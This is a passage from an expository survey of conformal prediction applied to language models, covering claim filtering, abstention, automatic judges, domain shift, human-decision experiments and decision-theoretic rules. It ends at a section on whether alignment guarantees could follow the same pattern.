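When a classifier diagnoses skin photographs, conformal prediction checks each diagnosis on a fixed list against a threshold. A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time and has no such list. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word answers, too many for any procedure to score.

A question put to a language model often has many equally correct answers. "Kentucky", "in Kentucky" and "on a farm near Hodgenville, Kentucky" all correctly answer "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" The model divides its probability among them, so a low probability for the wording in the answer key doesn't mean the model lacks the fact. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) note that a small difference in wording can also change the meaning abruptly. Removing "no" from "no fluid in the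 lungs" reverses the finding.

Researchers have responded by using multiple-choice questions, sampling several answers, deleting the doubtful parts of an answer, or withholding answers that look unreliable.

### Questions with listed options

The ordinary method works unchanged on multiple-choice questions. The model gives each option a probability, and the prediction set contains the options whose probability is high enough. Bhawesh Kumar and others published an early version of this in 2023.

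Few chatbot users supply a list of possible answers, so this design mainly suits exams, classification tasks and research on the models.

### Sampling until the set probably holds a good answer

Quach and colleagues build a set from answers that the model actually writes. Their procedure needs a test of whether an answer is acceptable, which the developer applies to the calibration cases, and three thresholds:

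1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set, or if the model gave it too low a probability. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. Otherwise return to the first step.

Suppose each sample has an independent 30% chance of being acceptable. Seven samples then contain at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. If the chance is only 10%, 20 samples reach just 88%. In practice the chance is unknown and varies between questions, so Quach and colleagues choose the three thresholds with Learn then Test, the method described earlier for certifying settings. This guarantees that, for most calibration sets, the output contains an acceptable answer at least as often as the user asked.

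They tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The models were a small report writer built on GPT-2, Google's T5-XL and Meta's LLaMA-13B, all now several generations old. Over 100 trials, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop sampling gave sets less than half as large as taking a fixed number of samples did, averaged over the targets tested. For the longer texts, the set sizes were similar, but the best stopping rule wasted fewer samples.

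A user who receives five answers, one of them probably good, still has to work out which one. Quach and colleagues therefore added a second filter that highlights individual sentences likely to be correct, with its own guarantee that all the highlighted sentences are correct.

Some coverage targets cannot be met, whatever thresholds the developer chooses. Suppose a model generates 20 samples per question, and none is acceptable for 300 of 2,000 calibration questions. Even returning all 20 would then fail about 15% of the time, so no selection rule can reach 90% coverage. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate this minimum failure rate before calibrating. They tested five open models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen3-14B, on six sets of questions that included medicine and finance. Coverage usually missed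 the target when the allowed failure rate was below the minimum and met it when the allowed rate was above. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but each increase helped less than the one before.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A reader usually wants one answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, start from a single answer and remove claims until the rest are probably all true. The steps are:

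1. Ask the model to split its answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim. The best of their scores comes from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many of them support the claim.
3. For each calibration question, have a person mark every claim as true or false, and record the score of the best-supported false claim.
4. Sort these recorded scores and take the one in position k as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, as in split conformal prediction.
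5. For a new question, delete every claim whose score is at or below the threshold, and have the model join the rest into a text.

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, studied at the Sorbonne, won two Nobel Prizes, had a mother who ran a school, and died in Paris. The last claim is false, since Curie died at a sanatorium in the French Alps. The developer has 19 calibration questions. Six of the answers contain no false claim, so they get a score below zero. In the other 13, the best-supported false claim scores 0 in three answers, 1 in four, 2 in three, 3 in two and 4 in one.

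For a 90% guarantee, k is 18 and the 18th smallest score is 3, so the filter keeps only claims that at least four of the five extra answers support. For 95%, k is 19 and the threshold is 4. For 60%, k is 12 and the threshold is 1.

| Claim | True? | Extra answers supporting it | Kept at 60% | Kept at 90% | Kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | Yes | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Won two Nobel Prizes | Yes | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
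| Studied at the Sorbonne | Yes | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Died in Paris | No | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Mother ran a school | Yes | 1 | No | No | No |

At 90%, the filter removes the false claim, but also the true one about the school, which the model rarely mentions. At 95%, it also removes the claim about the Sorbonne. At 99%, the 19 calibration questions are too few, so the filter has to delete every claim. The empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

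The proof uses the same rank argument as before. The new answer also has a best-supported false claim (or none), and its score is exchangeable with the 19 recorded ones. With probability at least 90%, that score is no higher than the threshold, so the filter deletes every false claim. The filtered text corresponds to a prediction set containing all the statements that are more specific and would make it true. Deleting details enlarges this set. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every town and farm in the state.

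Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, using 50 questions from each of three collections. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but removed roughly half of all claims. On questions people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points, from a little over 75%, and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the gain was similar, and filtering removed only about 10% of the claims.

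These figures come from small samples. When the researchers repeatedly calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the share of correct answers averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about nine percentage points. A developer with 25 calibration questions could easily get 70% correct answers when aiming for 80%.

Deletion works less well for reasoning. In one of the mathematics problems, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i. It worked out two correctly but got the sign of the third wrong, so its total was wrong. The filter removed the errors and kept correct steps, but what remained didn't solve the problem. In longer solutions, deleting one step may also make a later one meaningless. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) instead certifies the opening part of a chain of reasoning. Steps normally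 depend only on earlier ones, so this avoids leaving gaps.

### A guarantee that varies with the prompt

Filtering an answer to meet a 90% guarantee can remove nearly all of it, as happened with an example in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024). Asked "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote four sentences covering the recommended age, the two doses, how often to have them, and the advice to ask a healthcare provider. Almost the whole answer survived when the filter used a better score and a 63% guarantee.

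Part of the loss comes from poor scores. If a score ranked every false claim below every true one, the filter would never have to delete anything true. Cherian and colleagues took four existing scores, including the count of supporting answers and the model's estimate of its own confidence, and learned the combination that kept the most claims. On several thousand medical questions, with the guarantee set at 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

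They then let the guaranteed probability of correctness vary by prompt. They use one part of the data to train a rule that predicts, for each prompt, the highest probability at which the filter would still keep at least 70% of the claims. They use the other part to calibrate the filter at those levels, with the method for overlapping groups that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès had developed earlier. The user receives a fuller answer along with its own probability of correctness, which ranged from 50% to 85% in the medical tests.

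These probabilities are calibrated within groups that the developer lists in advance. For example, among medication questions whose answers carry a probability between 70% and 80%, the filtered answer is free of false claims between 70% and 80% of the time. This is more informative than a single average for all prompts, but it still describes a group of questions rather than one patient's question.

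Cherian and colleagues also ran an experiment on 8,516 short biographies. The scores were less accurate at predicting which claims were true here than on the medical questions, so the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography to avoid deleting too much. With a single threshold, the error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views, about whom the model had probably seen less text. With a threshold that varied with page views, the error rate was close to the target in every group, and the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

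The developer still has to choose between keeping more of an answer and making it more likely to be correct. A patient asking about a vaccine could see a nearly complete answer with a 63% chance of being free of errors, or a fragment with a 90% chance. The longer answer gives the patient more to read, but also more reason to check it.

### Answering only when the answer is likely to pass

An abstention method either releases a model's output unchanged or withholds it. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) call their version *Conformal Alignment*. They define alignment as "a desired property of an output that may vary with the context". In their experiments, an output has this property if it scores well enough on a chosen comparison with a reference answer. This is much narrower than making an AI system act as its developers or users intend.

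Conformal selection, applied to generated text, starts by comparing the language model's outputs on several hundred cases with reference answers and recording which ones pass. It uses part of these data to train a small model that predicts whether an output will pass, based on features such as how much 20 sampled answers to the same question agree. It uses the rest to calibrate a cut-off, so that the expected share of failures among the released outputs stays below a target.

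Gui and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with two open models from Meta. OPT-13B was wrong about half the time and LLaMA-2-13B-chat about a quarter of the time. With a target failure rate of 5%, the method released almost nothing from OPT-13B but about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2. The failure rate stayed within every target tested. When the researchers instead released answers to which the model assigned a high enough probability of being right, the failure rate exceeded the target because the models were overconfident.

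For chest X-rays, the method decides which computer-written reports can go to a doctor without further checks. The program CheXbert reads 14 yes-or-no labels from the generated report and from a radiologist's report, and the generated report counts as acceptable if at least 12 match. The failure rate again stayed within the target, and the method needed only about 500 reference reports to work well. The method released a smaller share of the acceptable reports than of the correct trivia answers.

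Quach and colleagues used the same archive of X-rays and the same program, but required all 14 labels to match. A report whose only error was missing a collapsed lung would fail their test and pass the one in *Conformal Alignment*. Each guarantee would be valid for its own definition of an acceptable report.

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and others published another version of abstention, which limits the probability that the model answers and is wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that users care about the error rate among the answers they see. A system can meet the 2024 limit by rarely answering, even if many of its answers are wrong.

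In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) aim to limit the error rate among released answers. They sample ten answers to each question and measure how much their meanings differ. The model answers only if this disagreement is below a threshold, chosen so that an upper confidence bound on the error rate does not exceed the target. The results below are for four of their seven open models on trivia questions, averaged over the random data splits in which some threshold passed.

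| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Share answered, 5% target | Share answered, 10% target | Splits with no valid threshold, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 99.9% | 0 of 100 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 94% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 52% | 34 of 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 57% | 99 of 100 |

LLaMA-3.1-8B makes more mistakes than Qwen2.5-14B but can answer more questions at the stricter target, presumably because disagreement among its samples is a better sign of error. Vicuna-7B essentially cannot reach a 5% error rate with this measure of uncertainty.

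The experiments used a looser test than the proof does. The theorem requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a correction for its length. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every disagreement score in the calibration data as a threshold, without the correction, and kept the largest that passed. The average error rate was still below the target for nearly every model. One exception was Vicuna-13B on a multiple-choice test of common sense, where a threshold passed in only 14 of 100 splits and the error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%, against a target of 5%.

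### Signals from inside the model

Xu and colleagues look for a better sign of error in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers passed from one layer to the next. As the model produces each word, they take three measurements of the blocks thought to store most of its factual knowledge: how much these blocks contribute to the representation, how far they turn its direction, and how close the result is to representations typical of correct answers. A small second model combines these measurements with the ordinary probabilities into an uncertainty score.

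The user then chooses what share of questions the model should answer, and conformal prediction sets the threshold on the uncertainty score. Suppose the model is right on 500 of 1,000 calibration questions and the user wants it to answer 40%. If 350 of the 500 right answers are among the 400 answers with the lowest uncertainty, about 87% of the answers it gives should be correct.

Xu and colleagues present a slightly lower version of this figure as a guaranteed minimum, but their proof treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy, when it is only an estimate. With 1,000 questions, the estimate is usually within about three percentage points of the true accuracy, so the figure is useful but not strictly guaranteed. The guarantee about how often the model answers doesn't have this problem.

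Across six collections of questions, 75% of the released answers were correct on average, more than with any other uncertainty score tested. The inference models were small, with three to eight billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). One of the collections, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions. There, the method gave a wrong answer from Google's Gemma-3-4B a higher uncertainty score than a right one 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the next-best method. On common-sense questions, the advantage was only one percentage point, 72% to 71%.

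The method doesn't change how the model is trained, but it requires access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an online service and sees only its text therefore can't use it. The company could still count how many sampled answers agree, since that requires only the text.

### Who decides that an answer is correct

Images in a dataset usually have labels before calibration, but someone has to judge each generated text answer after the model writes it. The guarantee covers only what that judge counts as an error.

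Mohri and Hashimoto judged all the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier judgments by paid crowd-workers. They counted subjective statements as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors. This careful checking explains why they had only 50 questions from each collection.

Cherian and colleagues used language models to make the thousands of judgments they needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the medical answers and also judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. Doctors did not write most of the reference answers for the test, and many came from another language model. Only 201 questions in one of the collections had reference answers from physicians that the researchers treated as a gold standard. If GPT-3.5-Turbo makes the same factual error in writing and in judging, the calibration can miss it.

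Automatic comparisons fail in other ways. For trivia questions, Gui and colleagues accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, is at least 0.3. The wrong answer "Louis Armstrong" scores 0.5 against the reference "Neil Armstrong" and passes, while the correct answer "the Big Apple" scores zero against "New York City" and fails. Dong and Shinnou instead compare sentences by meaning and accept a similarity of 0.6 or more. Li and colleagues tried cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and found that a stricter cut-off raises the lowest failure rate the method can guarantee, so how reliable the model appears depends partly on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

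A lenient judge can make the true error rate much higher than the stated one. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers and the judge would mark 50 as wrong, which meets a 5% target. If the judge recognises only two-thirds of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, 75 are actually wrong, a true error rate of 7.5%. Adding calibration data doesn't fix this, because the same judge scores it.

Xu and colleagues combined three judges: a specialised detector of unsupported statements and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Judges stronger than the model under test should catch more of its mistakes, though they can still share some of them. Gui and colleagues note that CheXbert's verdicts can differ from those of human readers, and suggest using human evaluations instead. Experts could also check a random sample of an automatic judge's verdicts, which would at least give an estimate of the discrepancy.

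### Calibration questions and users' prompts

The guarantees also assume that users' prompts are exchangeable with the calibration questions. A developer might calibrate on medical exam questions, but users might ask about tax, write in slang or paste in long documents.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured coverage when conformal prediction was calibrated on one subject and tested on another. They used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, which gives 272 ordered pairs, and 16 open models, including Llama-2, Mistral-7B and members of the Qwen and DeepSeek families. With a 90% target, every model had pairs for which coverage fell well below 90%. For several models, coverage was below the guaranteed level on more than half of the pairs.

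Lin and colleagues address this problem by adapting the weighting for covariate shift described in the previous section. Prompts are too varied to estimate directly how much more common each one is in the new subject, so they first use a separate model to convert every prompt into a list of 384 numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then estimate the weights from these lists with a classifier, as in the original method.

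In the standard weighted method, a new prompt unlike anything in the calibration set can receive so much weight that the prediction set includes every option. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions. This keeps the sets informative but gives up the full guarantee. Coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how much the nonconformity scores differ between the two subjects, and measuring that difference requires correct answers from the new subject.

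The method raised median coverage for all 16 models but made the prediction sets moderately larger. It helped most where the ordinary method had performed worst, and changed little where coverage was already adequate. It needs a batch of prompts from the new subject to set a threshold, so it suits a company moving into a new market better than a chatbot that gets a single unexpected question. Lin and colleagues have not yet extended it to free text.

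Cherian and colleagues' method keeps its guarantee for free-text answers when the mix of prompts changes, but only for kinds of change that the developer specifies beforehand. They acknowledge that the way people use a model may change until new prompts are no longer comparable with old ones. Updating the model causes a similar problem, because the old calibration answers came from a different system and someone has to generate and judge new ones.

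All the experiments in this section used research datasets, not live conversations with customers. The 2026 studies tested open models, most of them small and several from 2023. The best current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so a filter would probably delete less of their answers. The developer would still need to recalibrate the filter for each model.

The clearest commercial interest comes from insurance. Three of the five people who wrote the study on changes of subject work at Munich Re, which insures other insurers, and Lin did most of the work during an internship there. The paper reports tests on exam questions, though, and doesn't describe an insurance product that uses the method.

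## Whether prediction sets improve human decisions

A coverage guarantee applies to a set of answers, but the person who receives the set still has to pick one or take action. The sepsis study described earlier couldn't isolate the effect of its conformal step on nurses and doctors. Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different displays, though the largest recruited members of the public online rather than experts.

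### Sets of varying size against lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with three tasks. In the first, people saw a household object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 labels. In the second, they matched a Reddit comment to one of ten emotions. In the third, they decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as an athlete or a company.

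For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set made with RAPS. The researchers measured how often the top three labels contained the right one on the calibration data, then used that rate as the coverage target for the conformal sets. The two types of set therefore had nearly the same coverage, but the conformal sets varied in size and were smaller on average.

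| Task | Accuracy of model alone | Average conformal set | Gain over lists of three (effect size) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 1.7 labels | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 67% | 2.5 labels | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Names | 91% | 1.8 labels | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The evidence is weakest for this task, but the gain appeared in all three tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Participants were also much more accurate with conformal sets than with no help. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

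Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label. When the researchers repeated the emotions task with slightly larger sets, averaging 2.8 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had only one label.

The comparison somewhat favors conformal prediction because participants saw neither the model's scores nor its ranking of the labels, so they could identify its best guess from a one-label set but not from a list of three. Some of the gain may come from that alone. On the emotions and names tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than participants were with any of the displays, so a participant who always copied it would have done better than average.

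### Familiar and unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), a study from Hullman's laboratory, included the missing comparison. In it, 599 people each labeled 16 images, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, another saw the model's top answer with its softmax score, a third saw the top ten answers with scores, and the last saw a 95% prediction set. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to twelve of each person's images, which made them unfamiliar to the model.

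Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets, but results differed greatly between kinds of image. In this table, the figures in brackets are the share of images whose display contained the right label. "Hard" images are those where the model gave the right label a low probability.

| Images | Average set size | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
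|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 56% (40%) | 65% (100%) | 74% (90%) |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | 90% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 80% (100%) |
| Unfamiliar, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 17% (0%) | 36% (60%) | 45% (90%) |
| Unfamiliar, hard, larger sets | 91 | 41% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 51% (90%) |

On the easy unfamiliar images, every display contained the right label and the shortest one worked best, presumably because people had fewer wrong labels to read. On the hard unfamiliar images, prediction sets did best because the other displays usually left out the right label. People with sets were still right only about half the time, since one label is hard to find among 30 or 90. For hard familiar images, accuracy with prediction sets fell from 74% to 53% when the average set grew from 8 labels to about 52. Each group had only ten or twenty images, so the exact figures could change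 a good deal with different images.

Wrong suggestions also made people less accurate. On the hard, unfamiliar images with the largest prediction sets, people without help were right 52% of the time. People who saw prediction sets did about the same, while those who saw the top answer or the top ten were right much less often.

The study doesn't show what happens when coverage drops sharply, as it did in the kidney disease example in the first section. Hullman explains in a follow-up post that coverage stayed above 80% across all the altered images, so the researchers would have had to hand-pick examples to violate the guarantee badly.

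Participants offered to pay more for the displays than the displays had added to their bonuses. They earned a bonus for each correct label, and prediction sets raised the average bonus by about $0.98. They offered an average of $1.78 to have the sets again for a similar task. They offered slightly more, $1.84, for the top-ten display, although it had raised the bonus by less.

### Making people choose from the set

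In both experiments, people could ignore the prediction set. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed a system that requires people to choose from the set, and tested the idea in simulations. Under this rule, a person can't be right when the set omits the right answer, so accuracy can't exceed coverage.

The best coverage level balances how often the set contains the right answer against how often people pick that answer when it does. Suppose that with 99% coverage, people pick the right answer 85% of the time when it is in the set. Their overall accuracy is 0.99 × 85% = 84%. If 95% coverage allows smaller sets and raises that success rate to 93%, overall accuracy rises to 0.95 × 93% = 88%. If 85% coverage raises the success rate to 98%, overall accuracy falls to 0.85 × 98% = 83%.

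Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested prediction sets on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about distorted photographs with 16 possible labels. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier was right 85% of the time. In a strict version, participants had to choose a label from the prediction set unless it was empty. In a lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and choose any label. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level worth considering.

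The explanation is that people who could choose labels outside the set did not use this freedom well enough. In the lenient version, they found the right label outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right label was inside it. This comparison exaggerates the harm done by the freedom, because some of those wrong answers were other labels in the set, which the strict version also allows. But the direct difference in accuracy between the two versions doesn't depend on this comparison.

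The researchers also found a quick way to choose the coverage level. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each on people would be slow. They assumed that someone who picks the right label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. From one person's answer, they could then infer what would have happened under at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers can replace 120. They couldn't test this assumption directly, but people were more accurate with smaller sets on all but the easiest images, which is consistent with it.

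A strict system can still make some people worse off. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) define harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. Under the same assumption about smaller sets, harm can occur only when the set omits the right answer, so at 95% coverage it affects at most 5% of cases. They use conformal risk control to keep the rate of harm below a chosen limit, and find that a lower limit somewhat reduces accuracy.

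### What people know that the model does not

Prediction sets help most when people and models make different mistakes. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people without help did worst on the cases where the model produced its largest sets, so people and the model found the same cases difficult. In the labelling study, the model's uncertainty was a poor guide to what people could recognise. People without help were right on 52% of the hard unfamiliar images that produced the largest sets, but on only 24% of those that produced smaller ones.

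A doctor may also have information that the model lacks. A model might be given only a photograph of a mole, while the patient tells the doctor that it has doubled in size in a month. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that even a perfectly calibrated probability can be wrong for someone with extra information, because it averages over patients whose data look the same. Coverage has the same problem. If the doctor has no extra information, letting the model decide would usually give better results on average, and the problem is then how to persuade the doctor to trust it. The experiments so far mostly resemble this second situation, since participants saw the same picture or sentence that the model was given. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a strict system would suit a specialist who has examined the patient.

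Conformal sets are also not always the sets that most help a particular person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) constructs a case with three possible labels in which an expert is most accurate, at 60%, when choosing between the labels the model ranks second and third. The usual conformal scores add labels in the model's order, so they can't produce that set. The best set they can produce contains all three labels, and the expert's accuracy with it is 49%. Leaving out the model's top-ranked label can help if the expert tends to choose it when it is wrong.

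### When a mistake can be corrected

As mentioned earlier for forecasts, Recht argues that accurate sets hardly matter when people can correct a mistake later. This is a more basic challenge because it casts doubt on whether people need sets at all. A doctor who thinks a rash is eczema, for example, can prescribe a cream, see the patient again in two weeks and try something else if it hasn't worked.

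Hullman thinks a prediction set might remind a doctor of an overlooked diagnosis, but she concedes that it could distract the doctor if it lists conditions that don't apply. A set may also help correct a wrong diagnosis, because someone who knows the main alternatives knows what to look for at the next visit.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied in the comments on Hullman's post that the argument holds only under certain conditions. In a series of small decisions, gains and losses are roughly proportional to the outcome, so acting on the expected value is reasonable. Uncertainty matters much more for a single large decision that is hard to reverse.

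Gelman also asks what counts as a point prediction. If a model gives a 60% probability that someone will vote for a candidate, the point prediction could be 0.6 or simply "yes", and rounding to "yes" discards information that may matter to the decision. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, reporting only that the candidate will lose would be a terrible summary, because under a normal distribution the candidate still has about a 37% chance of winning. Hullman agreed that the definition of a point estimate is somewhat arbitrary. Recht's argument therefore doesn't show that a single answer is enough to decide on a biopsy or an operation.

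### A rule for cautious decision-makers

The experiments above counted right answers, which treats all errors as equally serious. In decision theory, each action has a value under each possible truth, and the problem is which action to choose. Calibrated probabilities make this choice easy for someone who wants the best average result, since they can act as if the probabilities were true.

A prediction set doesn't make clear what probabilities a decision maker should give the possible answers. Hullman and colleagues consider three answers, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% prediction set containing B and C. One user might give B and C a probability of 50% each. Another might keep their prior proportions and give 63% to B, 32% to C and 5% to A, although the guarantee doesn't mean that this particular set has a 95% chance of containing the right answer. Someone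 who knew how often each answer had been right when this exact set appeared could arrive at quite different probabilities.

The answer is clearer for a cautious person. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who wants a guaranteed minimum value for each decision, with a small allowed failure rate α. Write u(a, y) for the value of action a when the truth is y. The person needs a rule for choosing an action a(X) and a promised value v(X) such that

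P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ v(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

with the promised value as high as possible on average. The best rule is to look at the worst outcome of each action among the answers in the set, and choose the action whose worst outcome is best. Suppose a doctor assigns these values to three actions for a skin lesion:

| Action | Harmless growth | Basal cell carcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
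| Reassure the patient | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Take a biopsy | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| Operate at once | 40 | 95 | 100 |

If the set contains the harmless growth and basal cell carcinoma, the worst outcomes are 30, 80 and 40, so the doctor takes a biopsy. If it contains the two cancers, the worst outcomes are 0, 80 and 95, so the doctor operates.

A short argument shows why a cautious person loses nothing by using sets:

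1. If the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α, the chosen action achieves at least its worst value in the set whenever the set contains the truth. The promise therefore holds with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Now take any other rule that keeps its promises this often. For each patient, collect all the answers under which its action would be worth at least the promised value. These collections are prediction sets with coverage of at least 1 − α, and applying the worst-case rule to them promises at least as much.

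The best sets depend on the values in the table, so a set built only to be small may not be the most useful. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best sets don't always come from applying one threshold to a score. Their algorithm takes any model's predictions and a table of values, and builds sets suited to that table. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, it achieved higher value than existing methods at the same level of safety.

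The cautious rule can lead to a worse average result. Suppose the lesion has a 97% chance of being harmless and a 3% chance of being basal cell carcinoma, and the 99% set contains both. Reassurance has an average value of 97.9 and a biopsy about 80, so a doctor who wants the best average result would reassure the patient, but the cautious rule recommends the biopsy. The rule also ignores diagnoses outside the set, so it doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in the remaining 1% of cases.

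Hullman and colleagues accept that the cautious rule may suit some medical decisions, but they question whether coverage should come first. People may care more about avoiding large losses or keeping sets to a manageable size, so one could instead require a minimum value and then maximize coverage.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so its failures can be concentrated in one action. If it fails for 1% of patients, all among the 5% who go straight to surgery, a fifth of those operations have worse outcomes than guaranteed. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses this problem with a guarantee that holds for each action. A rarely chosen action would presumably need enough calibration cases of its own, as groups do when they are calibrated separately.

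## Whether alignment theory could copy the pattern

The argument for copying conformal prediction has four premises:

1. Conformal prediction spread because it is a cheap wrapper that people can add to a finished model.
2. A trusted judge can score alignment failures on sample cases.
3. The cases a system meets in use resemble those samples.
4. A bound on the average failure rate is worth having.

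If these claims are all true, alignment theorists have good reason to work on guarantees that developers can attach to finished models. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Researchers have built wrappers of this kind, but they defend their own methods rather than the general case. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several for language models. These wrappers limit toxic outputs, remove false claims, adjust outputs to properties that users want, balance helpfulness against harmlessness, or pass a case to a stronger automatic judge when a weaker one is unsure.

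### What a cheap wrapper explains

The history only partly supports the idea that conformal prediction spread because it was easy to use. It could already be wrapped around existing models during its two decades of obscurity, before well-placed statisticians and rising demand spread it. An equally convenient alignment guarantee could therefore also go unused for years.

Leaving training alone also has a price. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, call the freedom to use any model "a severe limitation", because the model never learns to produce good prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the standard methods they compared needed an average of 11 to 19 labels per set for 99% coverage. Their alternative, conformal training, rehearses the calibration while the model is still learning:

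1. Split each small batch of training cases in half.
2. Compute a threshold from one half and prediction sets for the other.
3. Adjust the model to make those sets smaller.
4. After training, discard these thresholds and calibrate on held-out cases as usual.

The third step works only if a small change in the model produces a small change in the sets, so Stutz and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth one. The guarantee is lost during training as a result, but the final calibration restores it. With the same conformal methods, models trained this way consistently produced smaller sets than normally trained models. Developers can also use conformal training to make particular wrong answers less likely to appear in the sets.

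A year earlier, Colombo and Vovk (2020) had reported a similar gain in *Training conformal predictors*, using a two-class digit task and a model with one adjustable parameter. Choosing that parameter to give low p-values to false labels produced better conformal predictors than choosing it to minimise ordinary errors. In COMPOSER, the sepsis model described earlier, the conformal step is also among parts that the developers trained together.

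Calibration provides the guarantee in all these cases, but training determines how useful it is. The same is true of a wrapper that withholds doubtful outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share it must withhold. Suppose a system fails in a share μ of all cases, the target failure rate among released outputs is α, and the wrapper releases a share p. Released outputs contribute at most αp to the overall failure rate, and withheld ones at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

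share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

In Kotte's tests, a small open model picked out names in a standard collection of news text with an average error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the best possible wrapper would have to withhold at least 36% of the model's answers to bring the average error of the rest down to 0.10. A model with 24 times as many parameters had an average error of 0.24, and a wrapper would have to withhold at least 16% of its answers to reach the same 0.10.

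When failures are rare, the formula allows the wrapper to withhold much less. If a system fails in 1% of cases and the target is one in a million, the wrapper has to withhold just under 1% of outputs. This requires a score that ranks every failure as more suspicious than every acceptable output, and Kotte shows that with a worse ranking the wrapper has to withhold more. For rare failures, then, most of the withholding probably depends on the quality of the score, and improving the score may require work on the model itself.

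### Failures that somebody can score

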